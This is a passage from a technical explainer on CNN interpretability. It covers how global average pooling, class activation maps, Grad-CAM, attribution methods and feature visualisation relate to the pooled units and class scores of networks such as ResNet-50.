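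The practical error is smaller than this suggests, because pixels near the centre have most of the influence. Luo and colleagues derive how concentrated it is by counting routes. With filters two pixels wide, a cell four layers up depends on five input pixels, and the numbers of routes from those pixels to the cell are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of equally weighted filters of width $k$ and stride 1, its standard deviation is

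$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

Twenty convolutional layers of width 3 have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the influence of those pixels has a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of it comes from the middle 15. The width of the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$, while the width of the region with most of the influence grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

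Trained networks are less regular, but measurements still show that the region influencing a unit is much smaller than its theoretical receptive field. Luo and colleagues backpropagated a gradient from the central output position of a ResNet for street scenes, where the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The region with appreciable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after.

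Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used a different method on two AlexNet-type networks. They covered small patches of a unit's top images, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and averaged the resulting maps after centring them on the most active position. In the last convolutional stage, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide. The measured field averaged 72 pixels in the network trained on scenes and 70 in the one trained on ImageNet, and individual units varied by about 20 pixels either way.

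If ResNet-50 had the same ratio as the street-scene network, the effective field of a final cell would be a little over 140 pixels across, more than four times the width of the 32-pixel square that represents the cell in a heatmap. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that much of the value of a red square over a dog's head could come from the neck and shoulders.

Masking can test whether the highlighted region caused a unit's response. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes a training method that passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything hidden except the region where the enlarged map exceeds its 90th percentile. If that region caused the response, the two maps should be very similar. The same comparison works for a pooled unit without retraining. A large change suggests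 that the unit depended on pixels outside the unmasked region, although the mask itself may also have changed the unit's value.

A late-layer heatmap can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, then applied methods based on class activation maps, which combine many feature maps into one heatmap for a class. Most of the methods still gave positive scores to the lower part. A unit map avoids this error on the feature-map grid because every cell's share of the unit's value is exact, but that accuracy is not guaranteed when cells are mapped to pixels.

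### Continuing the attribution to pixels

Occlusion, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are three common ways to trace a pooled value back to the pixels. All three need some notion of what it means for part of the image to be absent.

#### Occlusion

Occlusion means covering part of the image, running the network again and measuring how far the unit's value falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slides a grey square over the image and records a single channel's activity summed over all positions, which is the pooled value times the number of positions. In one photograph, the most active channel lost much of its activity when the square covered a dog's face. In another, the most active channel responded to text on a car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The regions behind a unit's value can therefore differ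 from those behind the class score, even for the most active unit.

A small square may hide too little of an eye to have any effect, and a large one blurs the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on class scores and, judging by eye, settles on 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Small squares also require more computation. Zhou and colleagues moved an 11-pixel patch in steps of 3 pixels, which took about 5,000 altered copies of each image.

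Occlusion can miss image regions when any one of them is enough to produce the unit's value. Suppose the value is $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ is 1 if the left eye is visible and 0 if it is covered, and $b$ is the same for the right eye. Covering either eye leaves the value at 1, so both eyes get a score of zero. The gradient is also zero, because a small change in either $a$ or $b$ has no effect when both eyes are visible.

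#### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients handles this case by starting from a baseline image $x'$, often entirely black, and gradually changing it into the real image $x$. It adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel $p$ receives

$$\phi_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example of the two eyes, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each eye gets a score of 0.5. The scores always add up to $z_k(x) - z_k(x')$, a property called completeness, so they explain the unit's difference from the baseline rather than its full value. If a unit has the value 0.34 on the photograph and 0.10 on a black image, the scores add up to 0.24. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero, even if the unit depends heavily on black fur.

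#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through the network and divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. As Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, write the basic rule, input $i$ receives from neuron $j$

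$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the input's value and $w_{ij}$ its weight. Applied to the average, the rule gives each cell $A_k(i,j)/49$, so the first step of LRP reproduces the unit map. It needs no baseline image, but it treats zero as the absence of a signal at every layer. Contributions of opposite sign can make the basic rule unstable. Contributions of 3.0 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so the inputs receive 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. Practical implementations use modified rules for different layers.

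Achtibat and colleagues restrict LRP to chosen channels by setting the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero during the backward pass. Their maps start from a class score. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) also describes maps that start from a unit's own activation, which later layers don't affect. For a pooled unit just before the linear head, the two maps differ only by a constant factor. Relevance that starts at the logit of class $c$ reaches unit $k$ as $w_{c,k}z_k$, and all relevance further back scales with it. If the weight is negative, the class-based map has the opposite signs to the unit's own map.

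Tracing relevance through channels also shows that one channel can draw evidence from several parts of an image. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) examines the 512 channels of a late convolutional layer on 200 animal photographs. The ten channels that carried the most evidence from the animal's head drew 76% of their evidence from there. Three of those ten were typically also among the ten that carried the most evidence from the body.

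### How faithful the pixel maps are

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Completeness, which means that the regions' shares add up to the unit's value, is not good evidence of faithfulness, because the shares can add up correctly even if every one of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass a test of it trivially.

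Perturbation tests are more informative. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance and measures how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. Both require choosing a replacement for missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet images. It found that the choice of replacement substantially changed the deletion ranking and could change which method ranked first.

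They also proved that this can happen in a linear model. If zeros replace the deleted pixels, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods. If the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and its average over noisy copies of the image are optimal. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the stability is not very reassuring.

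None of the standard replacements that Picard and colleagues tested removed the image's information without giving the network an unnatural input. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues instead optimise an image to bring the last layer's input as close to zero as possible, which in a network with global average pooling means bringing every pooled unit towards zero. This makes the image an attractive baseline for integrated gradients on a pooled unit, because the method would then divide almost all of the unit's value among the pixels. However, the image has to be generated separately for each network, and the optimisation may not find the best solution.

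Two other recent comparisons give mixed results. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 5.83 on a pixel-removal test where lower is better. The plain gradient scored 5.91, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image gave about 5.2. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports deletion tests on a ResNet-18, using versions of attribution maps that are guaranteed to be stable under small changes to the image. LRP and a method based on random masks caused the steepest initial drops in class confidence, while Grad-CAM, which enlarges a late-layer map, caused the smallest. For maps made at the final layer, most methods changed the prediction after one deletion step, including some that located the object poorly. Apparently, removing grid-shaped blocks disrupts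 the network whether or not the blocks are relevant.

These tests all measured class scores. A test of whether a pixel map is faithful to a pooled unit should measure $z_k$ instead, try more than one replacement for the deleted pixels, and compare the result with deleting equally large blocks elsewhere in the image. Otherwise, $z_k$ may fall just because the image was damaged.

### Location and property

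Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where a unit's response came from. Singla and Feizi illustrate this with two units from a robust ResNet-50, a network trained on adversarially perturbed images. In an outdoor scene, the first unit's heatmap covers the ground but not the water or sky, which is enough to show that the unit responds to the ground. In the other image, a cougar is behind wires and the heatmap's red area covers both, so it can't show whether the unit responds to the animal, the wires or the combination. An image optimised to raise the unit's value suggested that it responds to the wires.

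The cougar image is difficult partly because each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, while a wire may be only a few pixels wide. A good pixel-level map might separate the wires from the fur, but it wouldn't show whether the unit responds to thin lines, a mesh pattern or something metallic. The ground example has the same ambiguity, because "ground" could mean a brown colour, a grainy texture or a flat surface below a horizon.

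Agreement among viewers doesn't solve this problem. For each of 5,000 combinations of class and unit, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, showed crowd workers the unit's heatmaps on 15 images from the class and asked whether all the heatmaps focused on the same visual attribute. Most workers said yes for 95.26% of the combinations. This is good evidence that the heatmaps are consistent within a class, but workers could also have said yes for a unit whose heatmaps always covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it.

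Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people can use attribution maps to work out what a network relies on. They trained one network to depend on a black border around the image and another not to, then asked participants, 25 for each method, whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants who saw integrated gradients maps recognised the border's influence 53.7% of the time when it was present and ruled it out 49.7% of the time when it was absent, which is close to guessing. They also reported the highest confidence of any group. Participants who saw channel-specific maps with example images for each channel scored 89.1% and 72.6%. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the maps and how much from the examples.

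In one example from the same work, location barely helps to tell units apart. Four channels in a late layer of a VGG-16 network gave partly similar maps on a photograph of a remote control, all active along the same diagonal strip of buttons. In example images, channels 7 and 94 seemed to respond to round buttons and channel 357 to the layout of a keyboard. In the attribution for "remote control", channels 7 and 94 counted mainly in favour of the class and channel 357 against it.

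## How pooled values add up to a class score

The linear head computes the logit of class $c$ as $y_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, z_k + b_c$, where $w_{c,k} z_k$ is the contribution of unit $k$. Researchers often rank units by this contribution to choose which ones to study. A unit with a high pooled value $z_k$ contributes nothing if its weight for the class is zero.

Each pooled value is a mean over cells, so the logit also has a division by position. Writing out the mean and swapping the two sums gives

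$$y_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_k(i,j) + b_c\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the score of class $c$ in one cell. The constant can move inside the brackets because the mean of a constant is the constant itself. The logit is therefore exactly the mean of the cell scores.

In the following 2×2 example, the class has a weight of 2 for unit 1 and −1 for unit 2, and its constant is zero.

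| Cell | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled values give a logit of 2×1 − 1×1 = 1, which is also the mean of the cell scores. The logit can be split by unit, into +2 and −1, or by cell, into +2 from the top left, 0 from the top right and −0.5 from each bottom cell. In ResNet-50, splitting a class's logit by both channel and cell gives 100,352 terms.

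A cell can score zero even when its units are very active. If unit 1 had the value 2 and unit 2 the value 4 in the same cell, the score there would be 4 − 4 = 0. A map of one class's cell scores adds up 2,048 unit maps, some with positive weights and some with negative weights, so it can't show what any single unit did.

The linear head can also come before the average, as a convolutional layer with 1×1 filters, because the two steps give the same result in either order. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) uses this arrangement. This arrangement turns ResNet-50 into a network with one final map per class, like the 2013 design of Lin and colleagues, without changing any output. The new maps can have negative values because no ReLU follows them.

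### Class activation maps

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the class activation map, or CAM, which is the weighted sum of the final feature maps:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_k(i,j).$$

This is the cell score without the constant. The researchers set the constant to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. In a network that keeps the constant, the mean of the map is $y_c - b_c$. Leaving it out doesn't change the shape of one class's map, but it can change which class scores highest in a cell.

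To test the method, the researchers replaced the fully connected layers of three older networks with global average pooling and a linear head, and retrained them on ImageNet. The share of misclassified validation images rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. They then used the maps to locate objects by drawing a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. A network succeeded on an image if at least one of its five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. With a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, their best network failed on 37.1% of test images, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with object locations and 26.7% for the best location-trained network in the comparison.

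Zhou et al. (2016) also compared average pooling with maximum pooling in the same network. They expected average pooling to produce maps that cover more of the object, because a response in any cell raises the average, while only the highest response sets the maximum. The results fit this expectation, but the difference is small. With one guess, localisation failed on 56.4% of validation images with average pooling and 57.8% with maximum pooling.

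Accurate bounding boxes drawn from a map are weak evidence that the map explains a score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that a classifier may recognise a train by its tracks, in which case a correct map should highlight the tracks. For a network with global average pooling, the algebra guarantees that the map divides the logit correctly over the cells. The map's overlap with the object is therefore a property of the classifier, and a low overlap may mean that the classifier relies on the background.

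### Why three methods give one map

CAM requires a network that ends in an average and a linear head. Two later methods use gradients in place of the head's weights, so they also run on other designs. *Grad-CAM* averages the gradient of the logit over the cells of each feature map and uses the result as that map's weight:

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad G_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

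HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed, skips the averaging and multiplies every cell by its own gradient:

$$R_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\, A_k(i,j).$$

In a network with global average pooling and a linear head, the gradient for every cell of channel $k$ is $w_{c,k}/HW$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel, which changes nothing here because they are identical. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both give the CAM divided by $HW$, except that Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero. In the 2×2 example, the gradients are 0.5 for unit 1 and −0.25 for unit 2. HiResCAM gives 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the logit, while Grad-CAM gives 2, 0, 0 and 0. Agreement between the three methods on ResNet-50's last layer is therefore not independent confirmation.

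Grad-CAM removes negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the image. This helps locate objects, and without it the one-guess localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But clipping also removes all the evidence against the class, which is needed to understand the score. In the example, the clipped map adds up to 2, twice the actual logit.

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give different maps when the head has a separate weight for every cell. Suppose a channel has two cells, both with the value 2, and the head's weights for them are −1 and 3. The logit is 4. HiResCAM gives −2 and 6, which is what each cell contributes. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives 2 and 2, so it highlights the first cell even though that cell lowers the score.

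Draelos and Carin measured this difference on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that feed every cell directly into one linear layer. HiResCAM is exact for these networks by construction, while Grad-CAM's maps deviated from the true contributions for all 20 object classes in both networks. Yet in the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects slightly better (an average overlap score of 31.8% against 29.1%), and for most classes crowd workers more often judged them to be more focused on the object. For heads with several layers, neither method is guaranteed to match the true contributions.

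### When cell scores stop adding up

The equality between the logit and the mean of the cell scores requires that everything after the average be linear. A hidden layer in the head breaks it. Consider a head that computes the smaller of two pooled values, which takes a single hidden ReLU:

$$\min(z_1, z_2) = z_1 - \max(z_1 - z_2,\ 0).$$

If one cell has the values 2 and 0 for two features and another cell has 0 and 2, average pooling gives 1 for each feature, and the score is also 1. The same head gives 0 when applied to either cell separately. The score comes from combining the two features, which are present together only after pooling.

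Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one with a linear head and one with a three-layer head. Their accuracy was similar, at 70.5% and 71.4% respectively. Applying the linear head to each cell separately gave the correct class for 52.8% of the cells over the labelled object, compared with 16.3% for the three-layer head. Karjauv suggests that the larger head may rely on combinations of cues from different places, as in the example above.

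Normalisation after pooling has a similar effect. ConvNeXt subtracts the mean over all channels from each pooled value and divides by their standard deviation, then rescales the results and passes them to the linear head. If two cells have values (4, 0) and (0, 2) in two channels, the pooled values are (2, 1), which normalise to (1, −1). Normalising each cell before pooling gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose mean is (0, 0). For any one image, the class score can still be divided exactly among the cells if every cell uses the mean and standard deviation of the image's pooled values.

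The attention pooling in CLIP's ResNets also breaks the equality, and Karjauv's tests on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, suggest that this matters in practice. Linear heads trained on two frozen ResNet-50s were about equally accurate on whole images (47.1% for CLIP's network and 45.9% for one pretrained with global average pooling). When applied to single cells, the heads gave the correct class somewhere on the object in 50.7% of images for CLIP's network and 87.1% for the other. The two networks were also trained differently, which may explain part of the gap. Neither network's class score divided exactly among the cells, because these heads scaled their inputs to a fixed length.

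### Maps that change while the predictions stay the same

Even where the cell scores add up perfectly, they add up to a logit, and a logit on its own doesn't determine a prediction. Softmax computes the probability of class $c$ as

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{y_{c'}}}.$$

Adding a constant $C$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^C$, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Kim and colleagues object that the map changes anyway. In the 2×2 example, adding 2 to every logit raises the cell scores from 8, 0, −2 and −2 to 10, 2, 0 and 0. After clipping negative values and dividing by the maximum, the displayed map changes from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 0.2, 0, 0, so the top-right cell is now slightly highlighted. They acknowledge that subtracting the map's minimum before rescaling solves this particular problem.

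*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the same vector to the weights of every class can change the class's cell scores by different amounts in different cells. Suppose we add 3 to every class's weight for unit 2. Every logit rises by $3z_2$, so all the probabilities stay the same. The weights for the example class are now 2 and 2, and its cell scores are 8, 0, 4 and 4. The bottom row, which used to count against the class, now counts in its favour.

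Gairola and colleagues constructed two such heads for the same network, gave it a grid of photographs from different classes, and traced the scores back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. The photograph of the class being scored received 65.7% of the positive attribution with one head and 11.9% with the other. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove more generally that, for heads without constants, adding any one grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged.

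The sign of a weight therefore means little until something fixes the part that all classes share, which ordinary training partly does. For one image, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - t_c)\,z$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes a unit's average weight across classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that average towards zero. In a head trained this way, a positive weight means roughly that the unit raises this class's score more than it raises the average class's score. This convention is reasonable, but another head with the same predictions could follow a different one.

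Another solution is to train the head with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same amount to every class score then changes the loss, so training can't leave that amount arbitrary. Gairola and colleagues trained heads with binary cross-entropy and with softmax cross-entropy on the same frozen networks and found that binary cross-entropy consistently produced attribution maps more concentrated on objects of the class.

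#### Rescaling, and an alternative to CAM

Kim and colleagues also object that clipped cells show as zero even though changing them would change the output, and that a rescaled map no longer adds up to the output. Both problems come from how people display the maps, and reporting the raw cell scores avoids them. The raw scores still don't add up to the probability, which Kim and colleagues regard as the output that needs explaining.

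An alternative, CALM, changes the network so that the map's values add up to the predicted class probability. One branch estimates how likely each cell is to contain the decisive cue, and another estimates the class probabilities given that the cue is in that cell. Multiplying the two gives the cell's value in the class map. If two cells have location probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their map values are 0.72 and 0.06, and the prediction is the sum, 0.78. The shift problem disappears because the network applies softmax before summing.

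CALM requires retraining, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 70.4%, although accuracy rose slightly on a dataset of 200 bird species. It also can't explain an existing ResNet-50, because it replaces the pooled values that the classifier relies on.

### Comparing two classes

Anything added to all classes cancels when we subtract one class's score from another's:

$$y_c - y_d = \sum_k (w_{c,k} - w_{d,k})\, z_k + (b_c - b_d).$$

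This difference is also the logarithm of $p_c/p_d$, the ratio of the two classes' predicted probabilities. The difference between the two classes' scores at each cell shows exactly how the total difference is distributed over the image.

Suppose the example has a second class $d$, with weights of 1 for unit 1 and −2 for unit 2. Its cell scores are 4, 0, −4 and −4, and its logit is −1. Subtracting these scores from those of class $c$ gives a difference map of 4, 0, 2 and 2. Its mean is 2, so class $c$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as class $d$. Unit 2 lowers both logits, but it lowers that of $d$ more, so the bottom row is evidence for $c$ over $d$. Adding 3 to both classes' weights for unit 2 leaves the difference map unchanged.

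The subtraction has to come before any clipping. If we clip both maps first, they become 8, 0, 0, 0 and 4, 0, 0, 0. Their difference is then 4, 0, 0, 0, which leaves out the evidence in the bottom row.

A comparison with one rival class doesn't explain the whole probability. Setpal and Liu show that the probability of class $c$ depends on its difference maps with all the other classes:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_{d} e^{-(y_c - y_d)}}.$$

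For ImageNet this means 999 maps, plus a term of 1 for the class itself. Setpal and Liu also use a single summary map, the class's map minus the average map over all classes. This removes the part shared by all classes, but it gives an obvious rival and an irrelevant class equal weight and doesn't determine the probability. Comparing two classes therefore fully answers Kim and colleagues' first objection when the question is "why $c$ rather than $d$?", but only partly when it is "why $c$?".

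Pairwise maps are most useful for similar classes. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The ordinary maps for both classes cover the body, whereas the difference map highlights the wings. By default, their method subtracts 0.6 times the other class's score and averages over three similar classes. This leaves 40% of any shared addition in the map, and only a factor of 1 would cancel it completely.

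In their tests, the improvement over ordinary maps was consistent but modest. They hid the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how much more confidence fell for the correct class than for the most similar class. On a set of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.192 with their method and 0.174 with Grad-CAM.

Kim and colleagues had run a related test on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts. They scored how well the difference between two maps picked out those parts. CAM scored 29.6, CALM 34.3 and integrated gradients 15.7. They rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting them. This breaks the link to the ratio of probabilities, so the test may understate how well an exact difference map would do.

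Setpal and Liu used difference maps to study how much a network relies on backgrounds. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared by water and landbirds always on land. On the test images, 46% of the total absolute value of the map lay outside the bird, and accuracy fell from 98.7% to 41.7% when the backgrounds were swapped. They then trained the network with a loss that pushes the map towards zero outside the bird. The background share fell to 13%, and accuracy on swapped backgrounds rose to 73.3%. This is good evidence that the maps captured something the predictions depended on. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, the same training raised accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.8%, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about one point.

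### Naming a class in every cell

A CAM shows the scores of one chosen class. The dense readout applies the whole linear head to every cell, so that each cell has a score for every class. In ResNet-50 this gives 49,000 scores per image, and each cell's highest score names a class for that position. Karjauv tested how often these names are right, using five trained classifiers: EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, which are convolutional; Swin-B, a transformer; and MaxViT-B, a hybrid. (A transformer exchanges information between all parts of an image through attention.)

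The main test used ImageNet's validation photographs and the hand-drawn boxes around the labelled objects. Karjauv projected the boxes onto each model's 7×7 grid and counted a cell as part of the object if it contained any pixel of a box. A second test used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. It has no boxes, so any cell in the image could count. The table gives the results as percentages.

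| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Images with a correct object cell | Object cells that are correct | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-A images with any correct cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 7.2 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 17.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| MaxViT-B | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 23.3 | 56.9 |

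ResNet-50's head assigned the correct class to at least one object cell in 94.3% of the images, but to only 33.7% of all object cells. Some of the wrong cells lie in the corners of boxes, where there is no object. Others may cover fur or metal that fits several classes. The head also has no "background" class, so it assigns one of the 1,000 classes even to a cell over a blank wall.

Averaging is another reason why single cells can classify less accurately than the whole image. A class's logit is the average of its cell scores, but the class with the highest average may not have the highest score in any cell. Suppose three classes score 5, 4 and 0 in one cell and 0, 4 and 5 in another. Their means are 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so the second class has the highest logit despite coming second in both cells. A picture that shows only the top class in each cell leaves that class out.

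#### How lenient the "any cell" test is

Accepting any correct cell gives the network up to 49 guesses, so a fairer comparison would give the whole-image prediction as many guesses as there are different classes on the grid. With only five guesses, ResNet-50's ordinary output included the correct class for 95.1% of the ImageNet photographs, slightly more than the 94.3% for object cells. On those images, the high detection rate adds little to what the ordinary output already showed.

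On ImageNet-A, at least one grid cell predicted the correct class in 38.9% of the images, while the network's top prediction was correct in 7.2% and its top five included the correct class in 24.8%. Karjauv suggests that many of the failures happen because averaging dilutes a correct local response. That is plausible, but the test uses the true label to choose the cell, and a classifier would have to choose without it. Showing that averaging is at fault would require a different way of combining the same cell scores that recovers the lost accuracy.

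Background cells can also predict the correct class. In ResNet-50's grid, at least one did so in 34.5% of the ImageNet photographs, and this share fell only to 28.7% after Karjauv covered the object. For many classes, the object's surroundings evidently contribute to the network's prediction. For Swin-B, the share fell from 89.2% to 35.8%, probably because attention carries information from the object to the background cells.

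Covering an object can also create evidence for its class. When a mask hid the garden spiders, the share of images in which a background cell of ResNet-50 predicted "garden spider" rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. In one photograph, Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider, and the cells over the web correctly predicted "spider web". Adding the mask to the edited image switched some of those cells to "garden spider", so the mask caused the change, at least in that image.

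### The image as a bag of cells

Karjauv interprets these classifiers as a form of multiple-instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of instances and only the bag has a label. Here the image is the bag and its cells are the instances. A training label such as "dog" applies to the whole image and doesn't identify which cells contain the dog. Because the logit equals the mean cell score, a network with global average pooling and a linear head is mathematically identical to a multiple-instance learner that averages its instances' scores.

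Average pooling works best when evidence for the class covers much of the image. If one region is enough to show that the image belongs to the class, taking the maximum fits better. Averaging also makes the background contribute to every class score, which may encourage the network to learn features of typical surroundings.

To see whether such training can produce correct local predictions, Karjauv generated images with three to five geometric symbols from 20 classes, and labelled each image with only one of its symbols, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch matched the chosen label about 26% of the time, which is the best one can expect, since the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 is 26.1%. But 94% of the cells that overlapped a symbol predicted a symbol that was there. The network had learned to recognise the symbols locally, although no label gave a location and most of the symbols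 had no label.

These were simple shapes on plain backgrounds, and the result carries over poorly to photographs, where ResNet-50's figure is much lower. The word "instance" can also mislead, because the instances in a bag are supposed to be separate examples, but the receptive fields of ResNet-50's final cells overlap.

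## Feature visualisation of a pooled unit

A heatmap shows where a unit's response came from, but it often can't show which property of that region caused it. Researchers can look for that property with feature visualisation, which generates an image that makes the unit's value as high as possible. If the image is full of stripes, the unit may respond to stripes. Researchers also use the technique on the features of sparse autoencoders, models that re-express a layer's values as a larger set of directions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes it as typically necessary for interpreting those features.

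### The optimisation step by step

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

1. Fill an image $x$ with random noise.
2. Run the network and record the unit's value, $z_k(x)$.
3. Compute the gradient of $z_k$ with respect to every pixel value, and move the pixels a small step $\eta$ in that direction: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial z_k / \partial x$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

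Most versions also include a regulariser $R(x)$, which is large for images that look unnatural, and maximise

$$z_k(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the regulariser counts. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the same approach to convolutional networks and vision transformers, for intermediate layers as well as outputs.

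The first step can fail for a unit that follows a ReLU. If all 49 cells are zero on the noise image, the gradient is also zero, so the procedure has to start from a different image.

### Channel and neuron objectives

Lucent, a PyTorch library, can visualise a pooled unit with its default "channel" objective. Its documentation page *Native Objectives* defines this objective as the mean of a channel's feature map over all positions, which is $z_k$ in the last convolutional layer. The "neuron" objective instead maximises a single cell of the map, by default the one at the centre.

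The channel objective increases when a pattern repeats across the image. Suppose a dog's face raises four cells to 3.0 and leaves the other 45 at zero. One face gives a pooled value of 12/49, or 0.245, and twelve faces side by side give 144/49, or 2.94. Each cell responds to its face as before, so the increase comes entirely from the averaging. We should therefore expect an image tiled with dog faces from a unit whose cells each respond to one face, and the tiling isn't evidence that the unit detects groups of dogs.

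A unit that prefers groups could produce the same tiled image, so it helps to generate the neuron image too and compare the two. If the neuron image shows one face and the channel image shows many, the repetition probably comes from the average. If the neuron image also shows several faces, the central cell may respond to groups, which is possible because its receptive field covers the whole picture. If the neuron image shows a face and the channel image shows continuous fur, it may be that a face best raises one cell while fur best raises all 49.

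The channel image is the right one for claims about what maximises the pooled value that the linear head receives. The neuron image often looks more like what a photograph would contain. A more direct test is to paste one, two and four copies of the pattern onto a plain background. If the pooled value rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies, the unit is just adding up separate responses.

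### Why the unregularised result looks like noise

Without a regulariser, the procedure usually produces an image of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activates the unit. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the optimised image as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it.

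An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in a pooled unit's value. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing each by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the unit's value by only 0.00001. Together, these invisible changes raise it by 1.5, which is large for a pooled unit in ResNet-50, where values rarely exceed 2 on ordinary photographs. Whether a number must rise or fall to increase the unit's value can differ from one pixel to the next, so the combined change looks like noise. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, rely on the same sensitivity.

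The network's architecture also contributes to the high-frequency patterns. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others under only one, so the gradient tends to alternate between neighbouring pixels in a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation but says that the cause is not fully understood.

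### What each kind of regularisation adds and hides

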